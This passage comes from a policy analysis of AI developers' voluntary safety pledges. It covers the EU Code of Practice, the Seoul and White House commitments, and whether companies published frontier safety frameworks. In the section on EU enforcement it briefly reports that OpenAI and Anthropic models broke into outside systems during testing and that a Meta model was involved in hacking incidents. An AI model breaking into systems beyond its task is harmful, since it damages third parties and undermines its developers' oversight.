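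However, staying out does not free Meta from the Code, because the AI Office can still assess the company against it. The AI Office sent questions to developers in August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta may therefore have to justify its practices against the text it rejected. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed after their lawyers read the same text. Meta's lawyers may have sincerely disagreed with them, but the wording alone does not explain why only Meta refused.

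#### Copyright

Meta had reason to worry about copyright, though Kaplan's statement did not single it out. Authors were suing the company in the United States for training its models on pirated books, so a public commitment about how it obtained training data might have been awkward.

Anthropic was in a similar position, facing a class action over pirated books, when it signed the Code. That September, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Legal exposure over copyright was therefore not enough to keep every company out, although Meta may have judged its own case differently.

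The Code's structure is better evidence. If Meta had objected only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the other two. It signed none, so it either objected to the other chapters as well or wanted to reject the Code as a whole.

#### Open-weight models

Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it cannot take back the copies or watch how people use them. The Code's safety chapter, which Jackson says applies to Llama, calls for continued monitoring and reports of serious incidents. Both are easier for a company that runs its models on its own servers. Copyright concerns cannot explain why Meta rejected the safety chapter, but its open release of Llama could.

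Mistral's decision to sign all three chapters weakens this explanation, because the French company also releases the weights of many of its models. Google signed too, although it publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Neither is a perfect comparison, because Meta had made open release of its largest models central to its strategy. A better test would be whether Meta becomes willing to sign when it relies on models whose weights it keeps private. The Act requires makers of the most advanced models to manage the models' risks and report serious incidents even if they don't sign, so refusing the Code would not have solved the problem.

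#### Bargaining with Brussels

A public refusal can also be a way to press for weaker rules. In July 2025, companies were trying to delay the rules for general-purpose models, which were about to take effect. Kaplan cited the "Stop the Clock" petition, in which more than 40 large European businesses asked for a pause. Jackson reports that a group representing Apple, Google, Meta and several European companies asked for a delay of at least two years, which the EU refused.

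The American government also sided with the companies. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's "excessive regulation", and Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Meta could therefore expect some sympathy in Washington if it refused. Kaplan's complaint that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" sounds more like a policy argument than a legal objection to a specific clause.

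Staying out also left Meta room to negotiate later. Christoph explains that a developer under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. A company that disliked the Code might hope to settle on terms written for its own products. This procedure makes refusal less risky, but it gives Meta no special advantage because signatories can use it too.

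Google and Mistral both lobbied for a delay and still signed the Code. Google belonged to the group that asked for a two-year delay, and Mistral had signed the petition that Kaplan cited. Since companies could lobby and still sign, Meta must have seen some additional benefit in refusing or drawback in signing.

Later events don't settle the matter. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but the law firm WSGR notes that enforcement for general-purpose models was still due to start in August 2026. A company that had refused only to bargain for a delay might have signed then, since the rules were now enforceable. Meta was still missing from the Commission's list in September. It may have been holding out for the next revision, or it may have found that it could tolerate staying out.

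#### How much the refusal reveals

The best-supported explanation combines two of these motives. Meta seems to have thought the Code would increase its legal exposure in Europe, and it probably saw some political value in saying so loudly. Its record with other sponsors fits this explanation, since it signed President Trump's accord in 2026 but not President Macron's Paris Call. But Google did not sign the Paris Call either, so the pattern is only suggestive.

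A company with a strong safety motive might refuse for these reasons almost as readily as a company without one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30% of safety-motivated companies in Meta's position would refuse the Code, compared with 40% of the others. The refusal would then lower the probability that Meta has a safety motive from 50% to 43%. The refusal should count slightly against Meta, mainly because Meta could have signed the safety chapter alone.

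### xAI's choice between chapters

xAI took the option that Meta passed up and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach".

xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter gives a better controlled comparison than any between two companies, because the company, date, sponsor and political climate were the same for all three chapters and only the content differed. If xAI had opposed European regulation as such, or wanted to please the US government by defying the EU, it could have rejected the whole Code as Meta did. Its choice shows that it objected more to the transparency and copyright chapters than to the safety chapter.

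The safety chapter contains substantive requirements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer must set up a safety framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework has to cover four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sorts models into risk tiers by what they can do, and at least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has. The developer also has to report serious incidents quickly, with a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

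xAI rejected the transparency and copyright chapters, which both cover training data. Jackson summarises the transparency chapter as requiring information about a model's training data, licences, energy use and computing power, while the copyright chapter deals with whether developers obtained the data lawfully. Such information can help competitors, and can help authors and publishers decide whom to sue. xAI sued California at the end of 2025 over a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which supports the idea that it disliked disclosure.

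xAI turned down both the transparency and copyright chapters, though it could have signed either one alone. It must therefore have had some objection to each, but its choice does not reveal whether one objection was stronger.

xAI's signature on the safety chapter suggests, but does not prove, that the company cares about safety and merely dislikes paperwork about data. In the signing condition, the safety gain (sS) comes mostly from that chapter, so a company with a safety motive would be most inclined to sign it. Elon Musk's qualified support for California's SB 1047 is also consistent with this explanation.

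But xAI may also have signed the chapter that added the least work. It had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, which it finished late, and the Act would require similar work anyway. A company that wanted only to avoid extra questions from the AI Office would sign the chapters that added little work and opt out of the rest.

A partial signature can also earn a developer much of the credit for a full one. On the day the Commission released the list, Bertuzzi's report named xAI with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the major developers that had signed, and contrasted them with Meta, which had declined. A reader who stopped there would not learn that xAI had signed only one of the three chapters. All of these explanations predict the same signature, so telling them apart requires evidence of how well xAI carried out the chapter it signed.

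### Signing under protest

Google signed the whole Code while making some of the same complaints as Meta. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe. TechInformed quotes his three main concerns: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Microsoft's criticism was milder. Nanna-Louize Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said the company was signing to build further trust in its models, but that the Act "would benefit from simplification".

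Google's criticism makes its signature easier to interpret. A company that praises a pledge as it signs could have almost any motive, but one that signs a text it considers harmful presumably expects something in return. The Code offers easier compliance and less scrutiny, so Google's signature is fairly good evidence that it valued the legal benefit and poor evidence that it agreed with the Code.

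Walker may have exaggerated his concerns, since the AI Office will revise the Code and a company that has objected publicly is in a better position to ask for changes. Signatories also have a more direct channel to the AI Office, which chairs the Signatory Taskforce they set up to work out how to apply the Code consistently. A company that expects to be subject to these rules for years might sign in order to influence how officials interpret them. This benefit is part of L, the legal term in the signing condition, and a company that doesn't sign gives it up.

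If the American accusation that Brussels forced companies to sign were true, every signature would be weaker evidence of motive. The Commission did pressure companies by warning that those that didn't sign would face more questions. But Meta refused and still hadn't signed more than a year later, which shows that a large American company could say no. The pressure was probably enough to persuade undecided companies, so their signatures are the least informative about motive.

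### Who stayed out of the AI Pact?

In September 2024, ten months before the Code, the Commission opened an easier pledge for signature, the AI Pact. Companies that signed it promised to prepare for the AI Act before its rules took effect. The three core pledges were to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, to identify systems the Act would probably treat as high-risk, and to teach staff about AI. The Pact had no legal force and gave signatories no special way to prove compliance.

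More than 100 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all later signed the Code. Apple, Meta and Mistral were not on the first list. Meta said it was concentrating on complying with the Act and did not rule out joining later.

The Pact is useful for judging Meta's refusal because its core pledges did not cover copyright or the release of model weights, so neither issue can explain why Meta stayed out of it. If the same motive explains both decisions, it was probably a broader reluctance to make voluntary commitments to the Commission. But Meta never refused the Pact outright, and with its large legal department, it may have seen little point in promising to prepare for a law it had to obey anyway.

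Mistral, by contrast, was absent from the Pact, the easier pledge, but signed the more demanding Code. Its absence from the Pact would therefore have been a poor predictor of whether it would sign the Code. If signing depended only on how little a pledge required, Mistral would have signed the Pact and not the Code. The natural explanation is that only the Code offered a legal advantage, which was especially valuable to Mistral, a European company that could hardly leave the European market.

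### Why did Chinese developers sign elsewhere?

No major Chinese developer has ever been on the Code's list of signatories. But in December 2024, seventeen leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, signed a separate pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the state-backed AI Industry Alliance.

Much of the Chinese pledge resembles the one companies signed in Seoul. According to Zhang and colleagues, signatories promised to assess models for safety before making them public, to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, including by red-teaming, and to set up ways of managing security flaws and other risks. In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the companies added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI "in frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed the updated version.

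The resemblance to Seoul is limited because the Chinese promises that Zhang and colleagues quote cover testing and management, not publishing a safety framework, which is central to the Seoul text. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators make such frameworks compulsory, which would be less urgent if the industry pledge had already produced them.

#### What changes with the sponsor

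Suppose a company accepts a pledge from one sponsor and refuses an identical pledge from another. The cost of carrying it out (C) and the expected safety gain (S) are the same in both cases. The different answers must come from the other terms, namely what each sponsor can do for the company's business, reputation or legal position. A company that signs for only one sponsor has therefore revealed that these benefits decided its choice. It may still have a safety motive, but not one strong enough to make it sign without them.

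DeepSeek does not meet the conditions for this test. There is no sign that the organisers of the Seoul pledge approached it, so it may never have had the chance to refuse. The EU did invite every provider, but its Code requires much more than the Chinese pledge and has legal consequences. The two differ in sponsor, content and legal effect, so DeepSeek's choices alone can't show which of these mattered.

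Zhipu is a somewhat better comparison. It signed the Seoul commitments, which two foreign governments sponsored, so a general refusal to make promises to foreign governments cannot explain why it did not sign the EU Code. The Code's legal effect could explain it, but so could the amount of business Zhipu expected to do in Europe. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments later, have not signed the Code either.

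Signing an industry pledge at home probably demanded little of a Chinese company, and refusing was probably hard. China's rules for public generative AI services already required many providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, so the promise to test before release partly repeated a legal requirement. The pledge may still have added some attention to more severe dangers, because those assessments deal mainly with content, discrimination and reliability. The sponsor also has links to the state, which gives a company that depends on official goodwill a reason to sign regardless of its views on safety.

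DeepSeek's private conduct is more interesting than its signature. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that the company has tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but has not published the results. Tests that a company doesn't publicize are less likely to be meant to improve its reputation. But Chinese authorities are also interested in these dangers, so DeepSeek may have run the tests for the authorities. Outsiders also can't judge how serious the tests were without seeing the results.

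#### Possible reasons for absence from the Code

Chinese developers may also have had ordinary legal reasons to put off signing. Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply with the Act until August 2027, as WSGR explains, so a developer with only older models had less need of the Code at first. The Act also exempts providers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties unless a model poses systemic risk. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, and those whose models do not pose systemic risk would gain less from signing.

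A developer might also have thought that European regulators would ignore it, but that is harder to believe now that the European Commission has sent requests for information to Chinese start-ups too. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in October 2026, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*. She added that the most capable models now came from the United States and China. If Chinese developers begin to sign after receiving such requests, that would suggest they had not signed earlier because they faced too little legal pressure.

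### Has staying out cost Meta anything?

The Commission promised to treat signatories and non-signatories differently, and since August 2026 it has had the power to do so. If the difference is large, the 2025 signatures will look more like sensible legal planning, and Meta's refusal will look more damaging to the company.

The European Commission's list of signatories shrank during 2026, but only little-known organisations disappeared from it. The Commission did not explain why. These organisations may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have decided that they did not develop general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI could have withdrawn when enforcement began, but they were still on the September list. This suggests that they still found signing worthwhile, although withdrawing then would also have drawn attention they wanted to avoid.

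On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, in The Star, 2026). The Commission did not name the recipients.

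In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen gave some idea of how the Commission chose which developers to question about safety. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It did not send these questions to every provider, she said, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months.

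That exemption may have favoured signatories. The European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, and the AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025. Companies that had already explained their practices in those discussions would have less left to explain in August. But Virkkunen did not say that any company was exempt because it had signed, and a company that had not signed could have held such discussions too. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

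For copyright, the Commission seems to have chosen which companies to send requests to based on their conduct. Virkkunen said the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A signatory that had not published the summary could therefore receive a request, while a non-signatory that had done both might not.

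Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny after something goes wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents. Their models had broken into outside systems during testing that summer. Both companies had signed all three chapters of the code.

Borak reports that a Meta model was also involved in one of the year's hacking incidents. This could eventually allow a comparison that has been missing, between two signatories and a non-signatory, Meta, with similar problems under the same law. If the Commission demands more documents from Meta than from the signatories, asks for access to its models sooner or fines it more heavily for a similar failure, companies will know how signing affects their treatment. By October Virkkunen was still assessing the answers to the first requests, and there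 was no public evidence that Meta had been treated more harshly than the signatories.

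## Did the signatories do what they had promised?

Carrying out a pledge takes far more effort than signing it, so follow-through should distinguish safety-motivated companies from others better than a signature does. In the invented example of a pledge that nearly every company signs, a signatory had only a 52% chance of having a safety motive. If 80% of the signatories with that motive deliver on time, compared with 40% of the others, the chance rises to 69% for a signatory that delivers on time and falls to 27% for one that doesn't.

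A company's motives remain unclear even when it keeps its pledge, because reputation and coming law give it reasons to do so too. It may also have done the work before it signed, in which case the pledge didn't cause any additional action. Outsiders can usually see only what a company decides to publish.

### How the White House signatories scored

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed check of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 signatories, they used only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two team members independently scored all 480 items. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people answering at random would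 have agreed on about half, so the scores depend quite heavily on judgement.

The companies earned an average of 53% of the available points, or 52% according to the abstract of the shorter version that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%) and Apple last with four (13%). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least 15 months before it.

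All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. None convinced the scorers that it was helping citizens understand the technology. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for red-teaming that covered all the dangers on the White House list. They alone also earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

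Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, and lowest on protecting model weights, at 17%. The opposite would be expected if companies had kept mainly the promises that took little extra effort, because marking required new engineering, while model weights are valuable property that companies already had reason to protect.

The average score for marking is inflated because nine of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and the scorers gave them full points. The seven that did make such models averaged 84%, even though Apple scored zero, so most of them seem to have kept this promise. Many of them adopted an industry standard for recording where an image came from, which probably made it easier.

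The weight security score may reflect secrecy as much as poor security, since a company that describes its defences in detail also helps thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

The paper also gives two different averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 23% in a table of results. The difference comes from Palantir, which the scorers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it did not develop frontier models. With those points the companies earned 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, and without them 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. The lower figure is the better guide to what companies did, because Palantir got the only perfect score without having frontier model weights to protect.

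Half of Palantir's 14 points were for promises about models it doesn't make. Such default points also affect the overall score. If all nine companies without sound or image models earned their four marking points by default, then 39 of the study's 256 points, including Palantir's other three default points, were for promises that did not apply to the companies receiving them. Leaving those items out would lower the overall score from 53% to 49%.

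### What the scores can and cannot show

A company could do relevant work and receive no credit for it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no point for them, because the scorers found no evidence that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security. A company could also earn a point while doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the scorers noted that the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

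This reliance on disclosure makes it hard to test the reputation explanation. A company that signed for its reputation would be expected to deliver the visible parts of a pledge and neglect the rest, but the study measures only the visible parts. A company could score highly because it cares about safety or because it is good at publicising its work. The vagueness of the White House text adds to the difficulty, since the scorers had to decide what would count as "empowering" a safety team.

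The clearest pattern in the results is that earlier signatories scored higher. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0% on the study's item-by-item scores, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. This gap alone does not show that the companies most committed to safety signed first and then did the most.

But six of the seven July companies were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, at the time of the scoring, and those six averaged 74%. They were much larger or much closer to the frontier than most of the September group, so they had more staff to write reports and more models covered by the promises. The White House had chosen them first for much the same reason. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effects of size and frontier position.

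Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 36.7%, below the September average. It should have scored higher if signing early were what mattered, but it is a poor test case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off.

Forum membership also raised companies' scores directly, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence for two indicators, one on sharing information with other companies and one on belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap between members and the other ten companies shrinks from about 34 to about 30 percentage points, so most of the gap has some other cause.

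The study cannot show how much of this the companies would have done without the pledge, because it has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that didn't sign. Scores for xAI and Mistral, which were never on the White House list, would have helped. If those two companies had also earned about half the points, signing would seem to have made little difference. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

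### The framework that was due in February 2025

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists these frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, the list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, counting a draft from xAI. The December 2025 list has the same twelve companies.

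Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR put the other two, IBM and Samsung, in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The table gives the date of each company's first framework and shows whether it contains three elements the Seoul text called for: thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. These entries come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers the versions in use that December. The last column gives a quality score from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

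| Company | First published | Thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, days before Seoul | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
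| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Cohere | February 2025 | No | No | No | 8% |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| Nvidia | By March 2025 | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| xAI | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |

### How many frameworks did the pledge cause?

The Seoul pledge cannot have caused all twelve frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit. The promise to publish one therefore required nothing new of those three, and their existing frameworks were not follow-through on it. Those frameworks may still be evidence of a safety motive, and perhaps better evidence than a signature, since no government pledge required them at the time.

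Magic also published its framework before signing. The framework came out after the summit, but the company did not join the pledge until February 2025, seven months after publishing it. Magic may have signed because it already had what the pledge asked for.

That leaves eight companies whose frameworks could be additional action: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. Thirteen of the original sixteen signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of those had published one by March 2025 if xAI's draft counts. This rate of 54% is a fairer measure of follow-through than twelve out of twenty because it excludes companies that already had a framework when they signed.

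The dates suggest that the pledge had an effect. Most of the eight frameworks appeared within days of the deadline. More than half of all the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Companies that had planned to publish anyway would have had little reason to do so in the same fortnight.

A projection supports this, though it is crude. Three companies published frameworks in the eight months before Seoul. At that pace, three or four more would have done so by the French summit, but nine did. By this estimate, five or six of those frameworks would not have existed by then without the pledge. However, three documents are too few to establish a trend, and companies also copy one another.

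Upcoming EU law is another possible explanation. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August, and the experts drafting the EU Code were planning to ask the most advanced developers for a similar document. Microsoft and Amazon might have written theirs by the summer even without the pledge. If so, the pledge had the modest effect of getting them to do it six months earlier.

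Meta's framework is harder to explain as preparation for the EU Code. Meta published it on time in February, then refused in July to sign even the Code's safety chapter. A company that only wanted to prepare for the Code would be unlikely to refuse it once the preparation was done. Meta could still have been preparing for the Act itself or protecting its reputation, but its on-time publication should be given some weight against its later refusal.

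Fewer frameworks can be credited to the pledge under a stricter count. Six frameworks contain all three elements in the table, but three of them are older than the pledge. Only Meta, G42 and Microsoft wrote a framework with all three elements after signing.

Whether most signatories kept their promise can depend on the standard used. METR lists ten of the original sixteen signatories as having published a framework by March 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February that ten of the sixteen had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It counted Meta among those ten, although Meta had published a framework, and gave no company a grade above B-.

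### xAI's two missed deadlines

xAI met the February deadline only with a draft. The company then gave itself until 10 May to finish and missed that date as well, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 August, came six months after the summit.

The final text was also weaker in one respect. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft contained specific capability thresholds that xAI later removed. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were badly chosen, since a score on a public test is only a rough guide to danger. But it may instead have removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, and it would have had to explain itself if the draft had been final.

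The August framework does set numerical limits. xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model must also be dishonest less than half the time on a test that compares its answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. For hacking, xAI relied on training its models to refuse plainly criminal requests, citing outside testers' finding that the models were less capable than a human professional.

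xAI was more punctual when the law set the deadline. The framework requirement in California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and xAI (2025) dated the next version of its framework 31 December 2025. The company revised the framework again on 30 June 2026, about a month before the EU's rules became enforceable. That version adopted terms from the safety chapter of the EU Code (xAI, 2026).

xAI was late on its promises but met the statute's deadline, as a company that responds mainly to law would. Its signature on the EU's safety chapter therefore looks more like legal planning than a sign of a safety motive. This evidence is not conclusive, because xAI was a young company in early 2025 and may have become better organised by December.

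### Signatories without a framework

Some of the signatories that did not publish a framework could argue that they had no frontier model to write one about, because the pledge defines "frontier" relative to other models. Inflection, which had shrunk greatly by 2025, would have a reasonable case. But Cohere and Naver published frameworks even though they were not leading the field either.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the summit opened, when the document they were promising was almost due. Ten months later, neither had published it. A company that signs so close to a deadline should either have the work nearly finished or know that it will be late, and these two seem to have known they would be late. Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and did have frameworks.

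Mistral signed the EU Code, which asks developers to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so it may have written one without publishing it. That would satisfy the regulator but would not keep the Seoul promise to publish.

Meta kept the promise that had a deadline, but Mistral did not. Mistral had signed both pledges it was offered, while Meta refused one of its three, so a ranking of the two based on signatures alone would put Mistral first.

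### How good are the frameworks?

A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework commits it to very little. Stelling and Murray's team at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not address the criterion, to 100%, if it made an exemplary commitment. The median overall score was 18%.

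The criteria were deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on each criterion from its competitors. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without devising new provisions.

Much of the shortfall comes from wording that lets the company decide later. A framework that says the company "may consider" a pause scores lower than one that says it will pause. Several companies measure risk relative to what their competitors have released, so if one lowers its standards, the others can follow. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might catch a company breaking its own rules.

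The three frameworks that are older than the Seoul pledge average 29%, and the other nine average 16%. This gap is roughly what we would expect from Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties, if companies that wrote a framework only because they had promised one did the minimum. But the three older frameworks belong to leading developers that had revised them by 2025, which may also explain the gap. One of the three, Google DeepMind's, scored 20%, lower than the newer frameworks from Meta and G42. G42's third place calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the team discloses.

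These scores measure the promises in a framework, not whether the company keeps them. A careful company with a terse framework could therefore score below a careless one with a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had promised to share such results.

### Who had published by 2026?

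According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework two years after Seoul. The other five Seoul signatories it covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had all published one. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but whether a company has published a framework is a factual question. The index does not cover the other four companies that METR had listed as having no framework, so they may have published one since December 2025.

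Zhipu (listed in the index under its newer name, Z.ai) shows why a missing document is ambiguous. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, personally signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Unlike xAI and Mistral, the company also answered the institute's survey. Neither action suggests indifference to safety, yet Zhipu had not kept its central Seoul promise.

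The index also allows a comparison between signatories and non-signatories, which the White House study lacked. Seven experts graded each developer's approach to safety frameworks. Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul, and Alibaba Cloud, which had not, both received a D-. Mistral, a signatory, and DeepSeek, a non-signatory, both received an F. Four companies are too few to prove much, but among those without a framework, the signatories did no better than the others.

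Among the companies that had published frameworks, the institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status is based on its own answer to the survey, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that some of the promises had also become weaker by then.

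A new framework published in 2026 or later is poor evidence that a company is keeping a voluntary promise, because SB 53 now applies. Zhang and colleagues note that New York passed a similar requirement in December 2025. If Mistral or Zhipu publishes a framework now, the most likely explanation is that a law required it.

### What happens when a pledge requires a report?

Like the results of the White House commitments, those of the accord that twenty technology companies signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 have been hard for outsiders to check. The accord was aimed at deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The companies promised, among other things, to work on tools for detecting such content and to be open with the public about their efforts. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, assessed the accord a year later and criticised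 it for not requiring companies to report progress and for lacking any independent check on what they said about themselves. As a result, outsiders could not easily tell which companies had worked hard on the problem and which had merely signed.

In February 2025, the G7 tried the opposite design, a reporting exercise that companies joined by submitting a report, so none could join and then do nothing. Each company had to complete a long questionnaire on seven areas, including how it assesses risks, protects its systems and handles incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the answers in full.

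Of the nine developers that Future of Life Institute tracks, six are based in G7 countries, and all six signed the Seoul pledge. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports to the G7; Meta, xAI and Mistral did not. The three that reported already had frameworks before Seoul and could reuse much of what they had written. The questionnaire therefore probably took them less work than it would have taken Mistral, and their reports may describe little that they weren't already doing. The companies also wrote their own answers, so readers can compare what they say about their safety work but not how well they do it.

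## Did signatories keep their pledges when US regulation became less likely in 2025?

The Seoul signatories' frameworks were due on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. By then, federal regulation of AI in the United States had become much less likely. The change of government is a natural experiment, because an outside event altered one condition and observers can see how companies responded. With less legal benefit (L) at stake, companies that had signed mainly because they feared US law should have put less effort into their pledges.

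### What changed in Washington

On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, so rescinding it removed an existing duty as well as the prospect of new ones. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's agreement on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI.

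The administration also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House later reportedly pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop an AI safety bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes similar pressure over bills in Nebraska and Tennessee.

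The administration never formally withdrew the 2023 White House commitments, which by their own terms should have lasted longer if regulation was less likely.

### Work that continued

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published their first safety frameworks after Trump's inauguration, and xAI published a draft. If the four American companies among them had signed in Seoul only to prevent federal regulation, they could have let the deadline pass, as Mistral and Zhipu did. But they had probably written most of their frameworks by January, so abandoning the work would have saved little effort. Trump's election also did not change what the British and South Korean governments expected of the companies.

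Nvidia's decision to sign is harder to explain by fear of US law, because the company joined the Seoul pledge on 7 February, 18 days after the inauguration, when federal regulation was becoming less likely. It had published a framework by March.

Anthropic increased its safeguards in the same period. Its policy, first published in 2023, sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that require stricter protections for more capable models. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3, which guards mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed more accurate classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, to meet this standard. It did this work when it faced little threat of US regulation, which supports a safety motive. But Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable, and it would also have lost much of its reputation by ignoring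 its own policy, because it markets itself as the careful developer.

Government institutes also continued to test models. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, but did not close it. OpenAI agreed to let the center evaluate its models, and Anthropic's transparency page of July 2026 lists the center and the UK's AI Security Institute among the company's outside testers.

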